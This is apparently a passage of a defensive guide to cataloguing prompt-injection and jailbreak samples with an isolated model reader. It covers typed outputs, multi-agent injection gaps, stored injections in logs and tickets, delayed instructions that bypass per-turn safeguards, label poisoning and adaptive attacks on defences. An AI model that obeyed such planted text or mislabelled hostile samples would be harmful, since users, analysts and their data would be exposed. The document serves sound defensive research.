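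Typed output reduced the success rate of injections from 31.7% to zero against a shopping agent and from 63% to zero against a calendar agent. Both agents worked about as well as before. The shopping agent found the right product for 22.4% of requests with typed output and 21.8% without it, and the calendar agent arranged 91% of meetings with it and 90% without it. For an agent that fixes software bugs, typed output reduced attack success from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45% because the agent could no longer read the bug report's description of the problem.

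Some labels may have been wrong despite the zeros. In the shopping test, the quarantined model scored each product review from 0 to 10, and the agent saw only the median score. The attacker controlled one review per product, so a false score for that review would usually have had little effect. A catalogued sample has no honest reviews to offset a false label, since the attacker may have written all of it. Jacob and colleagues state that their method does not prevent deception. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable set of fields for the bug-fixing agent, and a catalogue's designers should expect the same.

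### What 96 possible outputs can carry

Suppose the reader fills in three fields for each sample. It chooses one of 12 attack types and one of four severity levels, and answers yes or no to whether the payload addresses an AI model. The number of possible outputs is

12 × 4 × 2 = 96,

and the most information that one output can carry is

log₂ 96 ≈ 6.6 bits.

An English keyboard can type 95 characters, counting letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space, so a single typed character also carries about 6.6 bits. A hijacked reader can therefore pass only about one character's worth of information to the rest of the pipeline, which is too little for a link, a command or a sentence. The operator wrote all the permitted values, so an output such as "role-play, high, yes" contains none of the attacker's words for a later model to follow.

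The limit applies to each sample, and an attacker can submit many. A thousand hijacked verdicts in the right order could in principle spell out a message of about a thousand characters. This would matter only if something in the pipeline decoded the labels back into text, which no ordinary catalogue does. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding. Their argument that a whole number cannot contain an instruction holds only if the number has an upper limit, as a severity score from 0 to 10 does, because a long enough number can encode any text.

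None of this stops the label from being wrong. An attacker who wants a false verdict needs only one of the 96 outputs, such as no attack at the lowest severity, and that output passes every format check. In ALIBI's tests, for example, the cover story got Gemini to return "benign", a permitted answer. Fixed output could even do worse than tags and a warning alone, as it did against forged authority in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment.

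Code can catch some of the reader's mistakes by comparing the fields. If one of the 12 types is "no attack", that type should appear only with the lowest severity and a "no". This rule reduces the possible outputs from 96 to 89, but an attacker who knows the format can easily satisfy it.

### Summaries and source positions

A 500-character free-text summary, with 95 possible characters at each position, can carry up to about 3,285 bits, roughly 500 times as much as the typed verdict. Ordinary English uses only a fraction of that, but an attacker needs only one sentence to instruct another model.

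Peters-Gill and colleagues show how this can happen even when every model in a system has protection. They set up three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

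The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as untrusted data and followed their plans. The coordinator's quarantined model then wrote a summary of the data, which the coordinator put into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction as a command and added an email to the outside address. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies to test control flow alone.

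Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. Attacks therefore rarely got through the gap between agents, but none had been designed to exploit it. A cataloguing team could create the same gap by having a second model write a weekly report from the reader's summaries, and the risk is greater if that model can also send email.

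The pipeline can avoid this by treating a summary like $VAR2. Code stores it and shows it to a person as plain text, without clickable links or images, and no model with tools reads it. For entries that other programs use, code can instead build a sentence from the typed fields, which is dull but contains only the operator's words.

A more informative option is for the reader to return positions in the source. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot for medicine leaflets that finds the relevant passages and displays only those, so every word the patient sees comes from the leaflet. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model similarly returns a file's number in a list and the first and last line numbers of the suspicious code.

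In a catalogue, code would number the lines of the reading copy, and the reader would return the numbers of the first and last lines of the passage that best supports its label. The code would then copy those lines from the evidence copy. A sample of 200 lines has 200 × 201 ÷ 2 = 20,100 possible passages, so the line numbers add only about 14.3 bits to the output.

A reader that marks positions in the sample instead of summarizing it cannot misquote the sample, invent a feature or add a missing step to a jailbreak, and a person can compare the label with the passage in seconds. But an attacker may still steer the reader to a harmless passage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about the leaflet chatbot, which could omit a warning in response to a hostile prompt. The selected passage is also the attacker's own text, so the pipeline has to handle it as carefully as the original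 sample.

Prose is still better for explaining what a program does, especially when its code is scrambled, and the bug-fixing results show how much can be lost without it. A sensible design gives other software only labels and positions, and reserves summaries for people who can check them against the sample.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Besides isolating the reader to limit what it can do if misled, developers can try to train it to be harder to mislead. StruQ, a method from researchers at Berkeley, puts the operator's instructions and the data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers. It then trains the model on examples with instructions hidden in the data, so that the model learns to follow only the operator's. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does what the operator asked over the one that obeys the injection.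 A successor, Meta SecAlign, applies this approach to a general-purpose model.

These methods reduce the success of familiar attacks, but attackers can adapt. Jacob and colleagues state that fine-tuned defences remain vulnerable to attackers who do, even those who can see only the model's output. David Wagner co-wrote that paper and the papers on StruQ and SecAlign, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on such defences. According to Ma and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues raised attack success above 90% against many published defences, although those tests assumed an attacker with the model's weights, plenty of computing power and full knowledge of the defence.

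Training can also make a model less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025) leaves SecAlign out of its comparison because such models did poorly on agent tasks even without an attack, largely because they had become worse at following instructions. This problem matters less for a reader that follows only one set of instructions, but the team would still have to test how well the trained model labels samples.

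SecureCAI applies similar training to security work. Ali and colleagues wrote principles for an assistant that reads logs, emails and malware. One principle is that the assistant should never treat text from a sample as an instruction from the analyst. They then trained a model to prefer answers that follow the principles. They report that attack success fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, while average performance on harmless samples rose from 91.5% to 95.1%. The full system takes about 23% longer to respond.

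The 4.3% is hard to rely on. Ali and colleagues give 51,750 as the size of both the training set and the test set and describe no split between them, so they may have tested the model on attacks it had already seen. They do not name the base model, so their work is hard to repeat. One term in their printed training formula also has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake, and using the formula as written would make unsafe answers more likely. Their test on four kinds of attack absent from the training data is more informative. The attacks' success rate in that test averaged 7.9% and reached 9.1% for role-play.

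David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests why such figures may never reach zero. Training, detection and marking are all attempts to add a boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. This argument is about how current models work and does not prove that no future model could do better. The practical advice is to rely on safeguards that do not involve a model, and to avoid using a model where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

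Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in security because attackers look for the 1% that works. That standard is right for deciding whether the reader may have tools, but too strict for judging its labels, since no available method gets every label right and even antivirus engines miss malware. A reader without tools is better if it is also well trained, because isolation does not make its labels more accurate, but good training does not justify giving it tools.

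### One reader, several readers or a person

Once the reader is isolated, the remaining problem is that it can still return a well-formed but false verdict. A team can look for false verdicts by comparing the reader's verdicts with those of ordinary detection software, other models or a person.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One reader with ordinary checks | Badly formed output, and labels that contradict a pattern search or a signature check | A false label that fits the other evidence |
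| Several different readers | Attacks that fool only some models, and occasional mistakes | Attacks that fool all of them, and evidence that extraction left out |
| One reader and a person | False claims that take outside knowledge or a closer look to expose | Samples that nobody sends for review, and errors that the person accepts from the reader |

Models vary in how easily they are fooled. When Ma and colleagues tried one fixed attack on five undefended models, it succeeded 58.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 50.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Those models were acting as agents rather than labelling samples, but the range is wide enough to suggest that a second reader can help.

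How much it helps depends on how often both readers fail on the same sample. Suppose the pipeline accepts a benign verdict only when readers A and B agree. The chance that a malicious sample gets through is then

P(A wrong and B wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong | A wrong).

If two readers each miss 10% of malicious samples and their errors are independent, only 1% of those samples get past both. If 60% of the samples that fool one reader also fool the other, 6% get past both. Published attack rates barely constrain this overlap. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same attacks could have fooled both models in anywhere from 9% to 50.4% of cases, compared with 29.5% if their errors were independent.

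Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to either model would reduce the overlap to at most 0.3%, but Haiku achieves that rate alone. A reader's resistance therefore matters more than the number of readers. A team should test each candidate on the same hostile samples and record which samples fool several models, instead of assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes.

Some of the errors that readers share come from the pipeline rather than the models. If extraction drops the harmful code from a file, every reader will judge the same incomplete text and may correctly find nothing wrong with it. A vague definition of "malicious" in the operator's prompt will also mislead them all. Giving one reader a different extract can expose the omission, though it also creates disagreements unrelated to an attack.

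Each additional reader also adds false alarms. If two readers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless samples, independently of each other, between them they flag 9.75%, which nearly doubles the number of false alarms a person must review. The readers should also work without seeing each other's explanations. If a payload misleads one reader, that reader's explanation can pass it to another in a more persuasive form, much as the agents in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's debate repeated a false comment to one another.

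People can do things that isolated readers cannot, such as contacting a supposed author or noticing that a company does not make the product a file describes, but they also get tired. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Neither source measures how often this happens. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

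A human reviewer who sees only the reader's account of a sample will repeat the reader's errors. The reviewer should open the sample itself, with any hidden text made visible, and judge it before seeing the label. If an attack fools every reader, the readers won't disagree and the sample won't be sent for review, so the team should also give reviewers a random selection of the samples that every reader called benign.

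## Storing and sharing the catalogue safely

A payload that did nothing to the isolated reader can still affect another model that reads it in the catalogue months later. A search assistant, coding agent or analyst's chatbot may have tools and passwords for the payload to exploit, which the isolated reader lacked.

### From the first reader to the second

Suppose a pipeline collects a software package whose description tells coding agents to send their access keys to an outside server. The reader correctly labels the package malicious, and the pipeline stores the label with the full description.

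The team then builds a search assistant for the catalogue. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the records into passages, finds those most similar to a question and puts them into a model's context. Weeks later, a developer's coding agent queries the catalogue to check whether the package is safe to install. The search may return the package's own description, which contains the payload, but miss the passage with the label. The agent can run commands and use the developer's keys, so the payload can now do what its author intended.

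In stored injection, hostile text sits in a database until a model retrieves it. In one documented case involving a security tool, Tenable planted text in a log, and it did nothing until someone asked Gemini Cloud Assist about that log.

Support and office tools have the same weakness. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public database of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2025 demonstration against Jira Service Management. An outsider filed a support ticket, and an employee's AI agent later processed it with the employee's permissions. In another demonstration, a post in a public Slack channel made Slack's assistant reveal a key from a private channel.

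An attacker can also write a payload to match a particular search. In a 2024 exercise that MITRE describes, researchers emailed a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that stores incoming emails in a searchable database. They worded the email to match a question about a company's bank details, but gave the attacker's account number. An injection in the email made Copilot rely on it alone. An attacker could likewise mislead a catalogue's users by wording a sample to match the questions analysts are likely to ask.

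Some stored injections need more help from the user than the headlines suggest. In 2026 Noma Labs showed that an instruction planted in a log entry could make the assistant in Grafana, a monitoring product, leak data through an image link. Grafana Labs fixed the flaw but objected that the attack required a user to tell the assistant to act on the planted text despite warnings. Varadarajan (2026) agrees in *The Ghost in Your AI Stack*. The need for user action makes the attack less alarming, but an analyst who asks an assistant to follow up on a log entry might well continue past a warning.

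A delayed instruction can also get past a safeguard that applies only when the text arrives. Google had stopped Gemini from using certain tools in the same conversation turn as it read untrusted data. According to MITRE, the security blog Embrace The Red got around this with an instruction that took effect in the next turn. In a catalogue the delay can last for years, so the restriction has to stay with the text for as long as the catalogue keeps it.

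Even MITRE's database could expose a model to payloads. At least five of its case studies print payload text in the general description field. One prints a prompt that researchers used to make a Claude agent delete a user's files. Human readers see this prompt in a box, but for a model that loads the data file, the box is just a few extra tokens around the payload. Current models may well ignore a prompt from October 2024, but a catalogue of recent payloads would be riskier. The description explains the attack before printing the prompt, so MITRE could move the prompt to a separate field with little inconvenience to readers.

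### A record with the payload kept apart

The following format separates text by who or what produced it. The last column shows what a model receives when it queries the catalogue without special permission.

| Field | Contents | Returned to models by default |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where and when the pipeline collected the sample, and who submitted it | Date and a source number |
| Hash | The fingerprint of the evidence copy | Yes |
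| Verified facts | What ordinary software checked, such as file size, a valid signature or whether the program ran | Yes |
| Claims | What the sample states about its maker and purpose | No |
| Labels | The reader's typed output | Yes |
| Model-written text | Any summary, marked as a model's work | No |
| Reader version | The model, the operator's prompt and the settings | Yes |
| Payload | The exact text or code | No |
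| History | Earlier labels, with who changed them, when and why | Dates and old labels |

The claims field needs almost as much protection as the payload field, because the attacker wrote its contents. A cover story consists entirely of claims. File names, account names and web addresses are also the attacker's words, even when software has verified that the sample contains them, so the default answer gives a source number instead of the submitter's chosen name.

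The payload should be in a separate store with its own permissions, linked to the record by its hash. Hiding a column on the search page isn't enough, because another program may request every field. The search index must also exclude the payload, since it could otherwise return payload text as a passage. Exports must keep the payload separate too. Filigran's connector, for instance, imports the raw text of each prompt into another platform, whose assistant may then search it.

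A metadata-only record can still contain a payload. Fetterman's CAIRN finds AI-related malware without downloading or running any program, which protects the analyst's computer. But the metadata it searches includes readable text extracted from the files, where attackers put comments addressed to AI analysts. CAIRN also supports workflows run by an AI agent. The agent should receive the names of the filters that matched, but the matching text should be withheld unless a person needs it.

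*Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026) is a good example of a real record. It comes from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages in open-source software, and covers a package from the Hades wave. The record keeps each contributor's report in a separate block, below an instruction not to edit it. It lists a hash and an import time for each version of a report, hashes for the package file, and the names of the finders and analyst. It gives the purpose of the planted weapons text without printing it.

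The record also has two weaknesses that a stricter format would prevent. The weapons text was in a file from a different package, gpsea, so a program reading the pyphetools record could attach that finding to the wrong file. Linking every finding to a file's hash would prevent this. OSV describes the text as causing AI scanners to skip the file, although the companies that analysed the Hades comment did not report that it had fooled a product. A record should have separate fields for the attacker's apparent aim and any observed effect.

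### When attackers distort the labels

Attackers can also damage a catalogue without misleading any model that reads it. MITRE dates its main example, "VirusTotal Poisoning", to 2020. An unknown person took a sample from a common ransomware family (ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment), used a freely available tool to rewrite its code into many variants, and uploaded them to VirusTotal.

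Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of a ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with equivalent readable text and the same compile time (when a program is built from its source). Their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Most of the variants would not run, but several security vendors still classified them as part of the family. According to MITRE, this poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family.

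The family label was partly right, since the files came from that ransomware. The mistake was to count broken copies as evidence of working malware and a growing outbreak. MITRE does not give the number of files or measure any detector's accuracy before and after the incident, so the case shows that labels can be distorted but not how much harm followed. The motive is also unknown.

A catalogue of jailbreaks would be easier to distort, because a reworded prompt is still readable text even if it no longer works as an attack. If a technique has 200 independent records and one person submits 1,800 variants of a single prompt, that person has written 90% of the technique's records. A detector trained on those records would learn that person's wording, and a report based on them would show a false trend.

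Grouping near-duplicates corrects the count. If sample i belongs to a group of cᵢ similar samples, the effective number of samples is

N = Σ (1 / cᵢ),

so each group counts once however large it is. If the original 200 have no near-duplicates, N is 201, and the flood makes up about 0.5% of the total. The catalogue should still show the raw count, because a thousand similar files may come from a real outbreak. In that case the files should come from many unconnected victims. An attacker can open several accounts to imitate this, so the number of submitters is only a clue.

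Duplicate detection also has to use more than hashes. Equivalent readable text and the shared compile time revealed that the ransomware files were related. Software can compare prompts after removing invisible characters and spacing differences, then group those that share long runs of words. This comparison can still miss a thoroughly reworded prompt.

Several records of an event may also depend on a single investigation. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database of AI failures, has nearly the same description as MITRE's, and both rely on McAfee's work, so they should not count as two confirmations. Likewise, OSV's record lists seven references, but two are repeats, one is the package's own page, and the other four lead to three sources. A catalogue should therefore record where each finding originated and count origins rather than pages or databases.

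Agreement between labels has the same problem. Several vendors put the broken files in the ransomware family, but they may have used similar methods or looked at one another's results. A cataloguing team can make a similar mistake if it trains a filter on its reader's verdicts and then counts a match between the two as confirmation. If a cover story has fooled the reader, the filter learns to accept it too. The team should train on labels that a person or separate evidence has confirmed, and hold back some confirmed samples to test the filter.

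Some wrong labels will still get in, so people need a way to correct them. The team should add each correction as a new entry without overwriting the old label. If it then discovers that a particular cover story works on one reader version, it can find every benign verdict from that version and run those samples again. Other organisations also need a list of changed records, because they may have copied the old ones. AVID's copy of the MITRE entry, for example, has not changed since March 2023, although MITRE last modified the original in March 2025. The two descriptions still match, but nothing in AVID's copy would alert its readers if MITRE corrected the original.

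### Who should receive the payloads

Full publication lets anyone read the exact payload, including defenders, who need it to write detection rules, repeat published experiments and test their own readers. For example, other people copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word, so a single search for it can find all their scripts.

The same copying is also evidence of misuse. Fetterman observed it over the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal. But the script is in a public code repository, so the copiers did not need a security report to find the comment. Fetterman printed the comment in full only in October 2026, after collecting the samples. Defenders probably add little risk by publishing a short, widely copied comment that often fails.

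Many jailbreaks are already public, including those in the datasets that Damianakis and Psounis merged, so withholding another copy protects almost nobody. A catalogue can still help attackers by sorting the prompts and reporting which ones work on current models, which saves them the testing. Success rates for individual payloads may therefore need more protection than the payloads themselves.

Redaction replaces the payload with a description of how it works, as in OSV's record. A developer deciding whether to remove a package needs nothing more, and an AI agent that reads the page doesn't encounter the payload. But a redacted record is not enough to test a reader or write a precise rule. He and Li's coding agent also built working attacks from only a description, so a redacted record should name the mechanism without giving the steps.

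CIRCL's *Prompt Injection & Jailbreak Techniques* (2026) shows how little control a publisher has over later copies. CIRCL's public vulnerability database contains a record of a "sighting" of one software flaw, and the record's content field holds text from a reference guide to injection and jailbreak techniques. The guide's author posted it elsewhere for defensive and educational use. Anyone who gives the record to a model also gives it part of the guide. If the author later removes an example from the original, the copy may remain.

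Vetted access limits payloads to people whose identity and purpose the catalogue's operator has checked. They can run full tests, while the public sees only the redacted record. Vetting takes staff time, slows urgent work and can exclude students and small teams. It also protects a jailbreak less well than a large private database, because one approved user can leak a few lines of text in seconds. A log of who opened each payload helps the operator investigate a leak but cannot undo it.

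Another option is to share the search method, as Fetterman does. Cisco Talos released CAIRN's toolkit publicly and plans to publish its findings over time. A team with access to a malware database can use the toolkit's filters to find samples without receiving payloads from Talos. But attackers can also read the filters and avoid the strings they match.

Access rules should vary by payload. Publishing a payload in full is reasonable if it is already widespread or if the affected company has fixed the flaw. Payloads that still work against current products, or that contain dangerous technical detail, should be available only to vetted users. For the rest, a sensible default is a public record with a redacted description and the payload's hash, so that people who already have the sample can confirm they are discussing the same one.

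The operator should review these choices as circumstances change. Tenable (2025) reported the Gemini Cloud Assist flaw to Google on 19 December 2024, which gave Google more than six months to respond before the researcher's conference talk, *Read Between The Logs* (2025), scheduled for July 2025. The operator can likewise restrict a new payload for a fixed period and then decide whether to publish it.

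### Keeping the catalogue out of training data

Developers train language models on large collections of web text, so a public catalogue may end up in a later model's training data. This can make tests unreliable, because a model may recognise the published payloads and still fail on new ones. The model could also learn from poisoned labels. Some training on the catalogue is desirable, though, because developers need examples of attacks to make models more resistant. The catalogue's operator can give developers a checked, versioned copy while trying to keep the public pages out of general training data.

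One precaution is to put a marker string, a long random code, in every file so that developers can find and remove those files before training a model. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included a document containing it, though that document could be an article about the marker rather than the catalogue itself. A model that fails to reproduce the code may still have been trained on the catalogue.

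BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, includes such a string with a request to keep its files out of training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. OpenAI found this in its own check and left BIG-bench out of the reported results. The report does not say whether those parts still contained the string. A marker keeps files out of training data only if the developer filters for it and every copy retains it.

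A website can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect certain pages. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say their training crawlers follow these requests. But compliance is voluntary, and the official standard, RFC 9309, notes that the rules are not a form of access control. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler to fetch pages from sites that had excluded it. Perplexity disputed this, and the accusation concerned fetching pages to answer questions rather than to train models.

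An exclusion request also covers only the site that makes it, so it does not apply to a payload that someone copies into another database, as happened with the guide in CIRCL's record. Both measures take little effort and are worth using, but a team should not rely on them for payloads it needs to keep private or samples it plans to use as tests, which belong behind a login. For payloads that anyone may download, a password-protected archive with a published password, as malware laboratories use, should at least keep the text away from crawlers that do not open such files.

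## Testing the pipeline and setting limits for its use

A team can use a few hundred samples, kept behind a login, to measure how often its pipeline fails and decide what people and programs may do with the results.

### A test with paired samples

The team first freezes a set of samples, keeping the exact files and their correct labels unchanged between tests. A person or separate evidence must have confirmed each label. The set also needs harmless files and articles that only quote an attack, because otherwise a reader that labels everything malicious would get a perfect score. Pandey and Bhujang included harmless entries in their log experiment for this reason.

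Next, the team makes altered copies, each with a test instruction that is meant to change the reader's report but would cause no damage if it worked. The copies should cover direct commands, forgeries, hidden text, fake error messages, padding and cover stories. Cover stories take longer to write because each has to fit its file. Pandey and Bhujang warn against testing only direct commands.

To test refusals, the team can replace the model with a small program that always refuses, and check that the pipeline records "no verdict". To test for attempted actions, the team can give the reader a dummy tool that logs each request and does nothing else. The real reader has no tools, so this test shows what might happen if someone later gave it one by mistake.

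The whole pipeline, starting with the parser, then processes the clean and altered versions of each sample with the same model, prompt and settings. A third version with neutral text of the same length is worth adding, because extra length alone can change a verdict. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so Cisco Talos advises testing each case several times with the exact prompts and tools that analysts will use.

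Suppose the team adds cover stories to n malicious samples. If b verdicts change from correct to false and d change from false to correct, the net increase in false verdicts is

(b − d) / n.

If 30 of 200 samples change for the worse and six change for the better, the net increase is 12%. Counting only the 30 would overstate the effect, though the six may be due to chance or to stories that backfired.

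The team should score five outcomes separately:

| Outcome | What counts | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | The reader labels a malicious sample benign, or the reverse | Software |
| Lowered severity | The reader still reports an attack, but as less serious | Software |
| Omission | The summary leaves out or plays down the attack | A person |
| Refusal | The pipeline gets no usable verdict | Software |
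| Attempted action | The reader requests a tool or a connection | Software |

A combined score for summaries and labels could hide a serious weakness, because the forged text in the log experiment corrupted nearly every summary but changed far fewer labels. Cisco Talos recommends setting acceptable limits for quality, cost, time, consistency and the share of usable answers. A very capable model may take half an hour to analyse one log, or fail to produce the required format.

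### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

A frozen set of attacks is good for comparing two versions of a pipeline, but real attackers can see what fails and try something else. Developers may also have trained or tuned a defence on the same public attacks they later use to test it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference it makes to adapt attacks to each defence. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their four methods were calculating changes to the text from the model's internal numbers, training a second model to write attacks, repeatedly rewriting the most successful attempts, and running an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

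| Kind of defence | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| Wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case tested, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel every case tested, MELON 76–95% |

A standard benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. The team used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

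Ma and colleagues' summary of this work assumes the attacker has the model's weights, but the rewriting method does not need them. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model attempts the same action both times. The rewriting method succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

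A format check would not have caught one attack on Data Sentinel that is especially relevant to a cataloguing reader. The attack kept the required output format but changed the task, so a model that was supposed to judge a text's sentiment classified it as spam or normal instead.

On a selected subset of cases, the rewriting method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors succeeded every time. The competitors numbered in the hundreds, and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, so their 100% rate is not that of a typical attacker. Nasr and colleagues also checked successful attacks by hand, because attacks can also fool a model that scores the results.

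All 12 defences are designed either to make a model resist attacks or to detect them. None limits what a misled model can do, so the results are not evidence against isolating the model that reads the payloads.

A cataloguing team can run a smaller version of this test. It gives one or more testers the operator's prompt and full details of the defences, lets them see the result of each attempt, and sets a fixed number of hours. Any model that helps write the attacks belongs in the separate system for producing payloads. The team then reports how many attempts each success took. Attackers get similar feedback from a pipeline that shows its verdicts to the people who submit samples. They learn much less from a private pipeline, so success rates above 90% probably overstate its risk.

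### Published results for current models

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, their reports on a model's safety tests. The results below cover attacks that arrive through outside content such as web pages.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% of queries |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan on coding, tool use and computer use | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
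| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks on a browser agent in 129 environments | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A model that reads and catalogues payloads faces indirect attacks, so the indirect figures are the relevant ones. Astra's figure does not apply to its sibling GPT-6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports 97.13% resistance for that model, which is a failure rate about 14 times Astra's.

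OpenAI's own test may overstate Astra's resistance to attacks, because the company also trained the model against an automated attacker of the same kind. The Gray Swan result is better evidence. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan's attacks achieved with OpenAI's safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on that test was 27.0%, so Astra did improve. But Gray Swan had collected the attacks months before Astra's release, so this is also a fixed test.

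Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. By September, OpenAI had dropped that test because recent models had almost no room left to improve on it.

VentureBeat also reports the Claude Opus 4.8 figures from Anthropic's May 2026 card. With safeguards on and the model's step-by-step reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments, so a team has to test the exact settings it will use. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An earlier VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6 reports that attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

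In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. The company's current models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that their card also covers prompt injection in agents, and a team that uses either model should start from that card. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra may not hold for it.

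Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives only improvements over earlier models, not absolute success rates. A team that wants to use the current Gemini 4 and finds no absolute rates for it will have to rely on its own tests.

The tests reported in system cards mostly measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, such as stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. A cover story that makes a reader model label malware benign would not count as a successful attack. System cards can help a team choose which models to try, but they do not show how often a reader model will return a false verdict.

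### An example with 10,000 samples a month

Suppose a pipeline receives 10,000 samples a month, 300 of which contain text meant to mislead the reader. At the average success rates in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment, attackers would corrupt about 80 records a month with no defence (26.6% of 300) and about 35 with the strongest defence (11.8%).

The example assumes that the team's samples and model behave like those in the experiment, which used artificial logs and a small model from 2024. It also assumes that attackers use the four types of hostile text equally often. The expected number of corrupted records changes considerably with the task and with the attackers' choices:

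| Task and attack | No defence | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, all four types | 80 | 35 |
| Labels only, all four types | 64 | 37 |
| Summaries only, all four types | 114 | 47 |
| Summaries only, always forged structure | 288 | 114 |

The last row is the most realistic for summaries once attackers know which type works. A stronger current model might do much better than any of these figures, but the team would have to run its own test to find out.

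Now suppose the team checks 200 of the month's records at random, and 35 are corrupted. The chance that the audit includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 200/10,000)³⁵ = 1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

The audit has only about an even chance of including a corrupted record, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Checking the 200 records takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. Raising the chance to 95% would require about 820 records and 205 hours.

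Focusing an audit on riskier samples requires far fewer checks. Suppose ordinary rules mark 1,000 samples as risky because they contain hidden text, provoked a refusal, contain unverified claims or caused readers to disagree. If the rules catch 25 of the 35 corrupted records, an audit of 150 risky samples and 50 others has about a 98% chance of including at least one corrupted record. If the rules catch only ten, the chance is still about 83%, but if attackers avoid every rule, it falls to about 18%.

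The team should always audit some samples that no rule marked. When it estimates the overall error rate, it also has to weight the error rates for marked and unmarked samples by each group's share of the collection, because marked samples make up 75% of this audit but only 10% of the collection.

A test with no failures also leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so a perfect score is compatible with a rate near 1%, or three corrupted records a month in this example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Direct commands never produced a benign label in the log experiment, but each condition had only 120 malicious entries, so the result for each is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

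These limits hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the real attacks. Inserting the same sentence into 300 files is closer to running one test than 300. Fixed tests also can't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting, however many are run.

### Rules for using the output

The test results should determine how much the team relies on the reader, but some limits should hold even after a perfect score.

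| What the output may do | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a queue | Attack type, severity, disagreement between readers | No sample leaves the queue because of its label |
| Inform a person's decision | A benign verdict on a file that another tool flagged, a summary, advice on how to respond | The person opens the sample |
| Never decide alone | Closing a case, releasing or blocking a file, running a command, changing a detection rule | A person decides, using evidence from outside the model |

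Letting the reader rank files is safer than letting it close them, but ranking can have the same effect. If analysts have time for only the first 500 files each day, a sample that the reader ranks last is effectively closed. The team can prevent this by setting a maximum wait for files that another tool flagged and by regularly reviewing a few samples from the bottom of the queue.

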